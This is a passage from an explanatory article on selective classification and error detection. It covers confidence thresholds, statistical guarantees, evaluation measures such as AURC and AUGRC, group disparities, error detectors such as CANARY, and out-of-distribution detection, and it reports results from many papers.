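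In this example, the first three terms add up to 8.5 points, but the gap is only 5. The same error can count twice, as a mistake that a better model would have avoided and as a case that would have been refused with a better score. Rabanser and Papernot call their formula an error budget but acknowledge that its terms interact. It is more useful as a checklist of possible causes than as a way to divide the gap into separate shares.

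### What the experiments found

Rabanser and Papernot varied the causes one at a time. On artificial data with two crescent-shaped classes, the gap grew when they made the classes overlap more or used a simpler model. On photographs, larger networks came closer to the limit, and results were worse on images whose labels people disagreed about.

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives results for three networks on CIFAR-100 from a test of whether better calibration narrows the gap. The gap here is an average over all acceptance rates.

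| Network and score | Average gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MSP | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| Small network, temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Small network, ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18, MSP | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| ResNet-18, temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-18, ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50, MSP | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| WideResNet-50, temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
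| WideResNet-50, ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but left its gap practically unchanged. Rescaling can change how many cases pass a fixed threshold such as 0.95, but it hardly changes how the cases rank by confidence.

Dividing the logits by a temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks first.

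Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps require finely tuned logits. That seems too strong, because once the temperature passes the point where two scores cross, their order can stay reversed. The measurements are better evidence than this argument that the swaps matter little, at least for these networks.

Ensembles narrowed the gap for all three networks, because averaging several networks can reorder the cases. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels as the network learns, also narrowed it for all three, but by less (to 0.081 for the small network).

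Changes in the images had a much larger effect than the choice of score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average gap was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 on the most heavily damaged ones. Refusal therefore worked almost perfectly on clean images but poorly on heavily damaged ones, where a user would need it most.

A smaller experiment tested Gemma 3 language models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. The gap was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion weights and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the most disagreement about the answer. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to label noise, but questions that cause disagreement are probably also harder, so the model's own limits may explain part of it.

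### A threshold with a guarantee

A low error rate on validation cases may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to attach a statistical guarantee to the threshold of a trained network. If the network gets k of n accepted validation cases wrong, they find the error rate b at which so few errors would be a rare accident:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

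C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the network makes 5 errors among 1,000 accepted cases, and δ is 0.05. The observed error rate is 0.5%, and solving for b gives about 1.05%. If the true rate were higher than b, a sample of 1,000 would contain five or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. The hospital can therefore state, with 95% statistical confidence, that the error rate among accepted cases is at most about 1.05%.

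This calculation is valid only if the hospital chose the threshold before looking at these cases. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the best one, that threshold is more likely to have few errors by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches by repeatedly halving the range of candidate thresholds, and it corrects for the repeated tries by dividing δ by the number of steps. With 1,250 validation cases, the search takes 11 steps, which raises the bound for 5 errors in 1,000 from 1.05% to about 1.4%.

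As with conformal prediction, the validation cases must be separate from the training data and come from the population the system will serve. The bound also requires independent random draws, so ten scans from one patient do not count as ten cases. Correct labels matter too, because the bound applies to disagreements with the recorded labels.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ set to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with a guaranteed error limit of 1%, a network that was about 93.5% accurate answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. Harder tasks required far more refusals, even with a 2% limit. The acceptance rate was 21% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. More accurate networks have appeared since, so these acceptance rates are out of date, but lowering the error limit still means refusing more images.

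A stricter threshold does not always give a stronger guarantee, because it leaves fewer accepted cases from which to estimate the error rate. If only 200 validation cases are accepted, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5% even with no errors, which is worse than the 1.05% for 5 errors in 1,000. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this effect on medical images, where the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as they refused more cases. They could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images of lymph node tissue than with 1,000.

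### Measures of selective performance

A hospital with a fixed threshold can report its acceptance rate and its error rate among accepted cases. Researchers comparing methods usually want a single number that covers all thresholds, but each of the common measures leaves something out.

The ranking measure from the first section, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, is usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It does not measure how many errors a classifier makes, so a classifier that is 60% accurate can have a higher AUROC (0.95) than one that is 99% accurate (0.80).

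The risk curve plots the error rate among accepted cases against the acceptance rate, and AURC is the area under it. AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, but errors with the highest scores affect it most. Among 1,000 cases, an error ranked first by score adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th, because it counts at every acceptance rate and makes up a large share of the accepted cases when few are accepted.

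The excess AURC, or e-AURC, is the AURC minus the area that a perfect ordering would leave. It equals the average gap in the CIFAR-100 results above. Subtracting that area is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues report in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that it does so only partly. Some of the improvement from larger networks and ensembles may therefore reflect better accuracy instead of better ranking.

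Traub and colleagues propose another measure, AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk curve. This curve shows the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong, so its denominator doesn't shrink as the system refuses more. An error with the highest score counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The area has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

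where acc is the accuracy with no refusals. The 60% accurate classifier above has an AUGRC of 0.092, and the 99% accurate one has 0.002, where lower is better. The measures give these results for the three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Errors among accepted cases at 80% acceptance | AUROC | e-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| B | 2% | 0.86 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
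| C | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.005 |

All the measures agree on the order here, but on real data they can disagree. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six datasets. On five of the datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC, because the other method had a few errors with very high scores. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

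Once a hospital has set its threshold, an accepted error does the same harm whether its score was just above the threshold or close to 1. This is a reason to prefer AUGRC to measures that penalise confident errors more heavily. But AUGRC still averages over acceptance rates that no hospital would use, and none of these measures shows who is harmed by the errors.

### Unequal effects on groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that refusing uncertain cases can improve average accuracy while widening the differences between groups. The study used five datasets in which networks tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One contained chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients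 with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the threshold increased. The results for the worst-served group varied:

- On MultiNLI, a language task, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system refused half of all cases, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
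- On CelebA, a task of judging hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy fell. The more confident the network was about this group, the more often it was wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested whether refusals were uneven across groups by comparing each system with a hypothetical one that accepted the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst-served group.

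Their explanation uses the margin, which is the classifier's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Zero confidence means a coin toss. A confidence threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with the same width but different centres, and the classifier is right in 84%, 60% and 40% of cases. A threshold one standard deviation from zero changes the accuracy of accepted answers to 96%, 68% and 32%. The third group's curve is centred on wrong answers, so most of the answers that remain are errors.

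A stricter threshold can never add an accepted error, though. In the 40% group, accepted errors fall from 60% to 23% of all cases, even as the accepted answers become less accurate. Whether the group is better off depends on what happens to the refused cases. If a competent doctor reviews them promptly, the classifier's mistakes harm fewer patients. But a doctor who trusts an answer because it passed the threshold will be wrong in a larger share of this group's accepted cases than before.

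Raising the threshold for the affected group alone would not help in a case like CelebA, where higher confidence goes with more errors. Jones and colleagues instead trained the networks with group DRO, a method that optimizes performance on the worst-served group rather than average performance. The resulting networks had similar accuracy across groups before any refusals, and refusing uncertain cases then improved accuracy for every group. However, developers often don't know which group each training case belongs to, and the method requires that information.

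Rabanser and Papernot recommend measuring the gap separately for each group, checking whether scores depend on misleading cues, and documenting what happens to people whose cases the system refuses. Documenting these outcomes matters because an institution could also refuse certain people's cases on purpose. Rabanser describes a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a burdensome review instead of openly rejecting them. In his experiments, an attack called Mirage lowered a model's confidence for chosen kinds of people without changing its predicted classes, so its accuracy stayed high.

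The proposed defence, Confidential Guardian, checks a set of reference cases for suppressed confidence. If the model assigns 0.6 confidence to its predictions for a group but gets 95% of them right, the group's points on a reliability diagram lie far above the diagonal. A cryptographic proof shows that the reported scores came from the model in use, without revealing the model. The check can only find suppression among the kinds of people in the reference data. It also needs a sensible tolerance for underconfidence, which can occur without deliberate suppression.

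## How are confident errors detected?

Raising the confidence threshold is a poor way to catch confident errors. If a network gives a wrong answer a score of 0.99, a threshold of 0.995 would reject it but also many right answers. In Gogulapati's test, 8 of the network's 708 errors were among its 5,000 most confident answers, so rejecting the less confident half of its answers would still leave those 8 errors.

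Detecting confident errors requires information beyond the confidence score. Researchers have looked for it in the other softmax outputs, the feature vector, and records of the network's earlier mistakes.

### What the maximum softmax probability leaves out

ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, represents each image by 768 features. We can think of these features as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. From any such point, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rises fastest in one direction:

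p × (w − w̄)

Here p is the MSP, w is the list of final-layer weights for the predicted class, and w̄ is the average of these lists over all classes, weighted by their softmax outputs. That leaves 767 independent directions at right angles to the MSP's gradient, in which small movements hardly change the MSP. Shin and Kim call this the blind spot of MSP.

The number makes the argument look stronger than it is, because any smooth single-number score has the same kind of blind spot, including the detector that Shin and Kim propose instead. They acknowledge that the calculation applies only to small movements, and that experiments have to show whether the missing directions contain anything useful.

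Softmax outputs retain less information about a classifier's features when there are fewer classes. In a benign-or-malignant classifier, both outputs depend only on the difference between the two logits. If the final layer takes 768 features, they can change by any amount along 767 independent directions without changing either output.

### Using all the softmax outputs

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, prove that the best possible error detector would rank cases by their true probability of error. Nobody knows that probability, so they estimate it from the sum of the squared softmax outputs:

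g = Σ_k p_k²

DOCTOR rejects an answer when (1 − g)/g is above a threshold, where g is the sum of the squared softmax probabilities. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 give g = 0.52, while 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 give g = 0.44. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.60 in both cases, but the second answer has a higher ratio and is therefore less reliable by DOCTOR's measure.

DOCTOR's score g, the sum of the squared softmax outputs, hardly improves on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for detecting confident errors. If the top output is 0.99, g lies between 0.9801 and 0.9802 however the network divides the remaining 0.01 among the other classes. With only two classes, DOCTOR ranks all cases exactly as MSP does.

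The gains reported for DOCTOR also call for some caution. On reviews of fashion products, it had an AUROC (the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one) of 0.897, compared with 0.874 for MSP. But the paper gives the same 0.897 for a second version of DOCTOR that only rescales MSP and so must have the same AUROC as MSP. At least part of the difference must therefore come from how the researchers calculated the ROC curves. To catch 95% of the errors on CIFAR-10, a variant that slightly alters each image before scoring rejected 13.9% of the right answers instead of 17.9%, but it needs access to the network's internal calculations.

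In Shin and Kim's later comparison, DOCTOR matched or beat the AUROC of MSP in only 59 of 385 test conditions.

### Distances to earlier cases

Trust Score, the ratio of distances described earlier, is low when the nearest training examples of another class are closer to the input than those of the predicted class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first discard the examples that are farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class, since these may be mislabelled or unusual.

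"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a very low trust score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a very high one means that it agrees. The best possible classifier also makes mistakes on ambiguous cases, so detecting disagreement with it is not the same as detecting errors.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" reports that Trust Score detected errors better than the classifier's confidence did on five small tabular datasets, with three types of classifier. On images it gave little or no improvement, and the paper describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. One likely reason is that the nearest and farthest examples end up at similar distances as the number of dimensions grows, which makes distance less informative.

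Trust Score did poorly in most later tests. In Shin and Kim's comparison, it matched or beat the AUROC of MSP in 17 of 385 conditions, and in the worst case its AUROC was 0.13 lower. It had the highest AUROC of all 20 detectors in 13 conditions, so distances contain some useful information. However, a hospital could not rely on Trust Score alone.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

Suppose a network gives a malignant lesion a score of 0.99 for "benign" and 0.01 for "malignant". The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.99, but the probability assigned to the true class is only 0.01. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) point out in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the true-class probability would be an excellent error detector. The answer must be right if this probability is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

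Computing the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct class requires the correct label, which a user doesn't have. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate this probability from the classifier's features. ConfidNet detected errors with an AUROC of 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and 0.863 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.915 and 0.857 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

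The main difficulty in training ConfidNet to detect errors is that it has few to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, got 95.6% of its training images right, but only 66.0% of the validation images. Training ConfidNet on separate validation images made it worse on five of six tasks, probably because those smaller sets did not contain many errors either.

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) presents RED, a method that corrects the maximum softmax probability (MSP) instead of replacing it. RED gives each case with a known label a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracts the MSP from the target. At an MSP of 0.95, the difference is −0.95 for a wrong answer and +0.05 for a right one. A Gaussian process, which predicts a value from those of similar cases, then estimates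 this difference for a new case. Two cases count as similar if both their inputs and their softmax outputs are close. RED adds the estimate to the new case's MSP, so an estimate of −0.40 lowers an MSP of 0.95 to 0.55.

If the new case is unlike any of the known ones, the estimate is close to zero and RED leaves the MSP almost unchanged. The Gaussian process's variance is also large, which can alert the user that the input is unfamiliar.

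Qiu and Miikkulainen compared the methods on 125 datasets, mostly small tables, and on image networks. The image results below are average precisions, which are high when most of the lowest-scoring cases are errors.

| Score | Average rank among 8 methods, 125 datasets | CIFAR-10, VGG16 network | CIFAR-100, VGG19 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.4 | 49.9% | 73.4% |
| MSP | 2.9 | 47.1% | 71.8% |
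| Trust Score | 3.9 | 48.8% | 72.6% |
| ConfidNet | 6.1 | 45.8% | 72.1% |

RED was significantly better than MSP on 87 datasets by this measure and significantly worse on none. It was better on 61 and worse on one by AUROC. But its lead on images was small, and ConfidNet was at a disadvantage there because every method received only the classifier's logits, while ConfidNet was designed to use the richer feature vector. RED cannot learn anything from a classifier that made no mistakes on the available data.

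*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) surveys the literature and concludes that elaborate methods rarely beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) and similar simple scores in careful evaluations.

### When extra information makes detection worse

Combining MSP with a distance can make error detection worse if the combination is poor. Gogulapati measured how far each image's features were from the average for its predicted class, then used logistic regression to combine this distance with MSP and entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax outputs are spread. AUROC fell from 0.924 without the distance to 0.881 with it. Among the 5,000 most trusted answers, errors rose from 8 to 34.

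Gogulapati's untested explanation is that thousands of confident answers have almost identical scores, so a little noise in the distance can reorder them. That is plausible, since the results worsened mostly among the confident answers. With 90% of images accepted, the numbers of errors were almost equal (282 and 286). The experiment used one training run and a very simple distance, so it doesn't rule out better combinations.

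### CANARY

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, also combines MSP with a distance. It works with an already trained network. For ViT-B/16, the steps are:

1. Collect the feature vectors of all training images that the network classified correctly. Find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions from every feature vector. This leaves 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its remaining features to those of the correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Keep the distance to the 100th nearest.
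3. Convert this distance to a percentile, r, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the MSP in the same way to m, the share of those images with a lower MSP.
4. Combine the two percentiles with a weight w, chosen on ordinary validation images:

score = m^w × r^(1−w)

(Shin and Kim use the logarithm of this score, which gives the same order.)

Suppose a network's confidence in an answer is higher than its confidence in 90% of its right answers, so m = 0.9. With w = 0.70, the combined score is 0.75 if the image is typical of the predicted class (r = 0.5) and 0.23 if it is very unusual for that class (r = 0.01). With w = 0.95, the value chosen for ViT-B/16, the scores are 0.87 and 0.72. CANARY therefore overrides MSP much less often on a network where MSP already works well.

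Shin and Kim remove the main directions because the final layer already uses them to separate the classes, so a distance along them mostly repeats the information in MSP. Their tests suggest that this step matters little once the two scores are combined. On the Swin-B network, where CANARY raised the average AUROC by 0.008, varying the number of directions removed from 0 to 512 changed the result by less than 0.001. Comparing each image only with its predicted class was more important. On the hardest photographs, using the distance to all the training images instead helped less, and for ViT-B/16 it made detection worse than MSP alone.

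CANARY was tested on five networks with 77 sets of shifted images each, 385 conditions in total. It matched or improved on MSP in 382 of them by e-AURC, the ranking measure used earlier, and in 379 by AUROC. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of MSP. By e-AURC, it was the best of 20 detectors in 308 conditions.

These 385 conditions are far from independent, because 375 of them use artificially damaged versions of the same photographs. The other ten use naturally difficult images and are more informative. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The table gives AUROC for both, with the networks ordered by how well MSP works on ordinary images.

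| Network | MSP, ordinary images | MSP, ImageNet-A | CANARY, ImageNet-A | MSP, ImageNet-R | CANARY, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.827 | 0.829 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.624 | 0.640 | 0.813 | 0.841 |

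CANARY generally helped more on networks where MSP was weaker on ordinary images. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit before having any shifted images. But a low AUROC for MSP on the difficult images does not predict a large benefit. MSP did worst with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where CANARY added almost nothing.

CANARY was also not the best detector in every condition. On ImageNet-R, a detector called fDBD, which measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes, had a higher AUROC for all five networks. In other conditions, its AUROC was up to 0.066 below that of MSP. CANARY's main advantage is that adding it to MSP rarely does harm, and it takes only about 50 microseconds per image.

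Shin and Kim state that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. If a melanoma produces the same features as an ordinary mole, the classifier's confidence and the image's distance will both look normal. Shin and Kim have not tested CANARY on medical images. Their measures also average over all thresholds, so they do not show what share of errors CANARY catches when the classifier's confidence is above, say, 0.99.

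### How many errors still pass

On ImageNet-A, the AUROC of MSP ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Even at 0.70, a wrong answer outscores a right one in 30% of pairs. To turn this into a number of accepted errors, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how many errors pass a threshold that accepts 80% of the right answers:

| AUROC | Example | Errors that pass |
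|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | ConvNeXt-B with MSP, ordinary images | 22% |
| 0.70 | ConvNeXt-B with MSP, ImageNet-A | 54% |
| 0.71 | ConvNeXt-B with CANARY, ImageNet-A | 52% |

If a network got 500 of 1,000 difficult images right, this threshold would accept 400 of the right answers and, with MSP, about 270 of the wrong ones, so about 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With CANARY, it would accept about ten fewer wrong answers.

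A stricter threshold soon becomes impractical. Under the same assumption, catching 95% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.70 means refusing 82% of the right answers. Granese and colleagues found that for a classifier of software reviews whose AUROC was just under 0.70, catching 95% of the errors meant refusing between 73% and 87% of the right answers, depending on the score.

### Stated and internal confidence

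A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. It can also state a confidence, such as "90%", if prompted. This stated confidence is generated text, whereas the internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to each word or part of a word in its answer.

In July 2026, Ferdous compared the two in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, chose from four possible answers for each of 100 food photographs. They did this for the original photograph and for 18 versions degraded by blur, compression, low light and similar changes, which gave 3,800 answers in total.

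Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its stated confidence was usually little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the internal confidence from the same answers separated them much better. With strong glare, the model got 13 of 100 answers wrong, and AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for internal confidence. With moderately low light, the AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.92, based on 8 errors.

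Some of the most striking results are based on very little evidence. On the original photographs, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and its internal confidence 0.92, but the model made only one error there. The advantage of internal confidence is still credible because it recurs across many kinds of image damage. SmolVLM gave a usable stated confidence in only one of five trial attempts, and its internal confidence was worse at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the original photographs.

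These results may not apply to larger models. Ferdous cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that stated confidence can be better calibrated than internal probabilities in language models trained on human feedback. But many users see only the text of an answer, and for these two small models the text left out most of the available warning.

Stated confidence and internal confidence both failed to signal errors on very dark photographs. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. A threshold on either score would accept most of these errors, so Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs.

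## What happens with unfamiliar or altered inputs?

Darkness, fog, a blurred camera or a new scanner can change how an input looks, but the correct answer is still among the classifier's classes. A very dark photograph of a meal still shows a meal, even if a food classifier fails to identify it. A new kind of object has no correct class, so a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog will always mislabel an aeroplane. Tampering is a separate danger because someone chooses the alteration to make the classifier fail.

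When conditions change, users usually want the classifier to keep working and to lower its confidence as its accuracy falls. When an input shows a kind of object that was not in the training data, the classifier should not assign it a label. To guard against tampering, a developer has to plan for the most harmful small change to an input rather than a typical one.

An input can also be unfamiliar to the network even though the developer planned for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car built to read traffic signs in Europe. Chinese signs are outside the car's intended use, but rare European signs are within it, and the network may not have learned them because few training images show them.

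### Confidence when conditions change

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling, a method of recalibrating a model's confidence, worked well on familiar data but often failed when the data changed even moderately. Hekler and colleagues later found that recalibration could make confidence less accurate on badly damaged photographs. Prediction sets can also contain the correct answer less often than intended when they are used at a new hospital.

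Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues reported the same problem in recent models for satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). They compared 16 image networks: eight trained on satellite or aerial images, seven trained on ordinary photographs, and one with random filters as a baseline. They left each network unchanged and trained only a new final layer, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

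On clean images, the two main groups were almost equally accurate and well calibrated. Cloud changed that, and temperature scaling did not help:

| Networks trained on | ECE, clean images | ECE, cloud level 3 | ECE, cloud level 3, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The researchers fitted the temperature to 400 clean images, as a developer normally would, but confidence already matched accuracy closely on those images, so there was little to correct. Averaging five final layers reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) somewhat at level 3, but raised it by 0.027 at level 5 for one network, Prithvi. A final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

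As average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud level 3 and 15% at level 5, the benefit of refusing the least confident 10% of images shrank to almost nothing. This is partly arithmetic, because at 34% accuracy even a perfect confidence ranking would raise the accuracy of the remaining 90% only to 38%. The excess AURC, which compares the actual ranking with a perfect one, is better evidence that the confidence scores themselves got worse. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3.

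Lehmann and colleagues also counted test images that networks misclassified with confidence above 0.9 and whose features had moved unusually far from those of their clean versions. Averaged over all three kinds of damage, these made up 14% of the test images for networks trained on satellite images and 6% for those trained on photographs.

One possible cause is that the satellite networks' features changed less when the images were damaged, which would have kept the final layer's confidence from falling much. The evidence for this is only a correlation, and one satellite network, Panopticon, is an exception because its features also changed little but it was the least overconfident of all. The damage was artificial, and retraining the whole network might have given different results. The most useful finding for choosing a model may be that the calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted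 the ranking under cloud. At level 3, the rank correlation was 0.07, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order.

### Two families of detector

A developer can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input seems and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Most detectors for classifiers belong to one of two families.

Uncertainty-based detectors use the logits or softmax outputs. The simplest flags any input with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). Others use the largest logit or the entropy of the softmax outputs.

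Distance-based detectors use the feature vector. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of the nearest class and allows for how much each feature normally varies:

d² = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input 5 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 25, which is very unusual. An input 5 units away along the second has a squared distance of only 1. CANARY also measures distances between features, but uses them to find wrong answers among the known classes.

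### The case against both families

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither family of detectors measures what users need to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Distance-based detectors measure whether the input's features are unusual, and uncertainty-based detectors measure how uncertain the network's choice is among the classes it was trained on. Both can miss an image of an aeroplane given to a network trained on cats and dogs, if the image happens to share the features the network uses to tell the two apart.

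To demonstrate this, they trained a network to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that a random dog image scored as less familiar than a random image from the known classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

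The same thing happens in larger networks, though less severely. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on difficult unfamiliar images was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this an irreducible error for any method that uses those features. But the test measures only what a linear classifier can do, and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining images.

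Distance-based detectors are also limited because only some features help reveal a given kind of unfamiliar object. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and a developer does not know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

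Uncertainty-based detectors of unfamiliar images fail in two ways. They flag familiar images that are merely ambiguous, such as a photograph containing two known objects. The detectors separated such photographs from images of new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also miss new objects that the network classifies confidently. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

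In a language test, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of them, SNLI, involves the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples may be harmless. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the dog example, where the network could not give a right answer.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

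- Combining distance with uncertainty helped on some datasets but not consistently, and it cannot help where the features themselves overlap.
- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images improved the detection of most new objects. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known objects in changed conditions.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the examples of "other". A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
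- Bayesian methods measure doubt about the network's weights, and this doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In one experiment, more training data made detection worse.

A model that estimates how common an input is in the training data cannot determine from that alone whether the input is more likely to come from somewhere else. That also depends on how common the input is in the other source, which cannot be estimated from the training data. In an experiment with image features, such a model's detection of unfamiliar images improved when researchers deliberately made it fit the familiar ones less well.

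### When detection can be learned

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still be possible despite these failures. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, using only familiar examples, can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions are enough to make it possible.

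A detector can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs if there is a known gap between them. For example, if no unfamiliar input is ever within 2 units of a familiar one, the detector can accept every input within 2 units of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without a known gap, a detector would have to reject most familiar inputs to be sure of rejecting every unfamiliar one, even if the two kinds never coincide, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible boundaries.

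Detection is also possible without a fixed gap if the probability of either familiar or unfamiliar inputs changes across the input space no faster than a known limit. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often have such helpful properties, which would explain why detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks.

The two papers are compatible. Photographs of dogs and cats may be well separated as images, but a network can remove the gap when it converts them into features. The theorem then no longer applies to a detector that uses only those features. A detector that worked directly on the images would keep the gap but might need far too many examples, because the number required grows steeply with the number of dimensions, as it does when estimating probabilities from similar cases.

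### Detectors as one layer of protection

A detector that misses many unfamiliar inputs can still be useful if other safeguards exist. Engineers first describe the conditions in which a system will operate, and their argument that it is safe holds only under those conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* presents detectors as one way to notice that the system has left them. An alarm can bring in a human operator, switch the system to a simpler and safer mode, or prompt the developer to collect new data.

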